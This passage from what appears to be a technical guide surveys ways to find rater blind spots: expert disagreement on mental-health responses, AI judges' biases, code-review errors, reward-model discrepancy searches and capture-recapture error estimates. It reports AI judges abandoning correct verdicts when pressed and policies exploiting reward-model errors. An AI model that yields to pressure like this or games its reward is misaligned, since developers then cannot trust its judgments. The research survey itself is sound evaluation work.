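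On other tasks, experts disagree about what a good output is. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to mental-health messages on eight qualities, after a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between responses, was only 0.09 to 0.30 for a single rater. The correlation would also be low if raters had similar standards and the responses were about equally good, but these psychiatrists clearly had different standards.

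The psychiatrists disagreed most about whether a response was open about the limits of AI. One gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 out of 5, reserving high marks for those that explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The second psychiatrist gave 170 responses a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2.

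The two psychiatrists had probably noticed the same things but valued them differently. If the researchers had asked whether each response mentioned that it came from an AI, the psychiatrists would probably have given the same answer. Experts are therefore more useful for finding blind spots when they answer specific factual questions than when they give general ratings.

The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses that might support suicidal thoughts or self-harm than about those concerning attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, even though the stakes were higher. Jafari and colleagues say that suicide and self-harm caused the most disagreement, but in their own figures responses that might reinforce hallucinations caused slightly more.

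### AI judges as a reference

AI judges can review far more pairs than experts can, and their disagreements with people are often worth checking. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed cases where an AI model and human annotators had labelled an argument differently. The annotators were wrong in 28.6% of the disagreements with OpenAI's o3-mini and 41.9% of those with GPT-4o. OpenAI's critic models also led contractors to find problems in answers that earlier raters had called flawless.

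An AI judge can pick a winner without detecting a real difference between the answers. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1 judged 5,103 pairs of answers from Search Arena. It called only 4.25% of them ties, while human voters had called 20.5% ties and another 11.4% "both bad". Where the voters had picked a winner, GPT-4.1 chose the other answer 32% of the time.

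The researchers also compared the votes with a count of facts. Software used GPT-4.1 to list the facts that a good answer should contain, then scored each answer by how many it included. This method produced more ties than GPT-4.1's direct verdicts did. When both the method and the voters picked a winner, they agreed about 70% of the time, compared with 68% for the direct verdicts.

Such a count could flag pairs that people called ties even though one answer contained many more facts. It would be less reliable for finding false claims, because the software drew its list partly from the answers, so the list could include false claims.

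AI judges can also respond to things unrelated to quality. Xu and colleagues found that their scores shifted in response to notes about an answer's source or popularity, such as one stating that 87% of reviewers had found it unhelpful. Gharsallah and colleagues found that methods that split an answer into claims and compare them with a reference tracked graded factual errors better than AI judges that gave an overall verdict.

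Wu gave 15 AI judges a version of the choice-swap experiment. Each judge picked an answer and explained why, and Wu then replied as though it had picked the other one. Nine judges accepted the swap in at most 1.5% of cases, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%. When the judges first gave only their choice, without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six of the 15 judges almost always objected, whether or not they had given reasons.

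Wu also described the judges' choices correctly but pressed the judges to change them. The median judge did so 91.4% of the time. A developer should therefore start a new conversation for every comparison, repeat it with the outputs swapped, and treat a changed verdict as a sign that the judge can't reliably tell the outputs apart.

With code, an AI judge may accept incorrect programs or reject correct ones. In the experiments by Crupi and colleagues, GPT-4-turbo was the best of eight judges but still accepted half of the incorrect programs. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) tested newer models on pairs of correct and buggy programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted only about 1–7% of the buggy programs, depending on the problems and instructions, but rejected 26–62% of the correct ones. Asking judges to explain their verdicts often increased false rejections. On one set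 of problems, GPT-4o's false rejection rate rose from 35.9% to 74.1%.

A judge used to search for blind spots can raise more false alarms than real ones. Suppose raters have approved 1,000 programs, 100 of which contain bugs. A judge that flags 93% of the buggy programs and 58% of the correct ones would flag 93 programs with bugs and 522 without, so only 15% of its flags would be right.

The judges in both studies had to decide without running the code. Jin and Chen propose having the judge suggest a fix, then running tests on both the original and the corrected program. A developer could also ask the judge for an input that makes the program fail, then run the program on it. This filters out most imaginary bugs without relying on the judge's explanation, but it can't find bugs the judge missed.

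### Outputs on which reward models disagree

When two reward models disagree strongly about a pair, at least one of them has probably learned something wrong. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, search for the pairs with the largest value of:

|[s₁(A) − s₁(B)] − [s₂(A) − s₂(B)]|

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two reward models' scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the first model gives outputs A and B scores of 0.9 and 0.3, and the second gives them 0.4 and 0.6, the margins are 0.6 and −0.2, and the discrepancy is 0.8.

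The researchers generated five answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which makes 10,000 answer pairs. For every two of the ten reward models, they took the ten answer pairs on which the two disagreed most, 450 in all, and had Claude Sonnet 4 choose the better answer in each. The best reward model agreed with Claude on 91.6% of its pairs and the worst on 24.9%. Some reward models preferred short answers to questions that needed a fuller explanation.

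The search can exaggerate such gaps. If one extreme output stretches a reward model's scale, its margins on all other pairs shrink. The search will then mostly select pairs to which the other model gives large margins, which gives that model an advantage.

These pairs revealed faults in reward models, but probably few of them involved rater blind spots. Three researchers judged 200 of the pairs, and their majority verdict matched Claude's on 94.5% of them, so people could evidently see a difference in most of the pairs.

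A developer could instead compare a reward model trained on ordinary raters' choices with one trained on choices by people who had time to check sources. If the second model scores outputs with correct dates much higher than outputs with wrong ones, and the first doesn't, dates would be a good candidate for a planted-difference test. Luo and colleagues did not try this.

Agreement between reward models is weaker evidence. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, report that reward models trained on the same data can perform similarly on familiar outputs but diverge when developers use them to train a policy. Combining several reward models reduced how much the policy exploited their errors, but did not eliminate the problem because all the models shared some errors. Reward models that all learned from raters who never checked dates may agree in giving dates no weight.

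### Errors that no judge can see

A planted-difference test covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. Audits and comparisons can reveal unexpected differences, but only those that an embedding represents or that a judge or reward model responds to. In the study of argument labels, the researchers reviewed only cases where people and AI disagreed, and acknowledged that they didn't know how often both were wrong.

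A developer can use two independent judges to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose an expert finds 40 wrong dates in a set of biographies and an AI judge finds 30, with 20 on both lists. The AI judge found half of the errors the expert found, so if it also found half of all errors, there are 60 in total. The two lists contain 50 different errors, which leaves about 10 that neither judge found. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

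The estimate assumes that if one judge misses an error, the other is no less likely to find it. Suppose the biographies also contain 100 wrong dates copied from a reference work that both judges trust. Neither judge will report any of them, and the estimate will still be 60. Those errors may go unnoticed unless someone finds an older document that contradicts the reference work.
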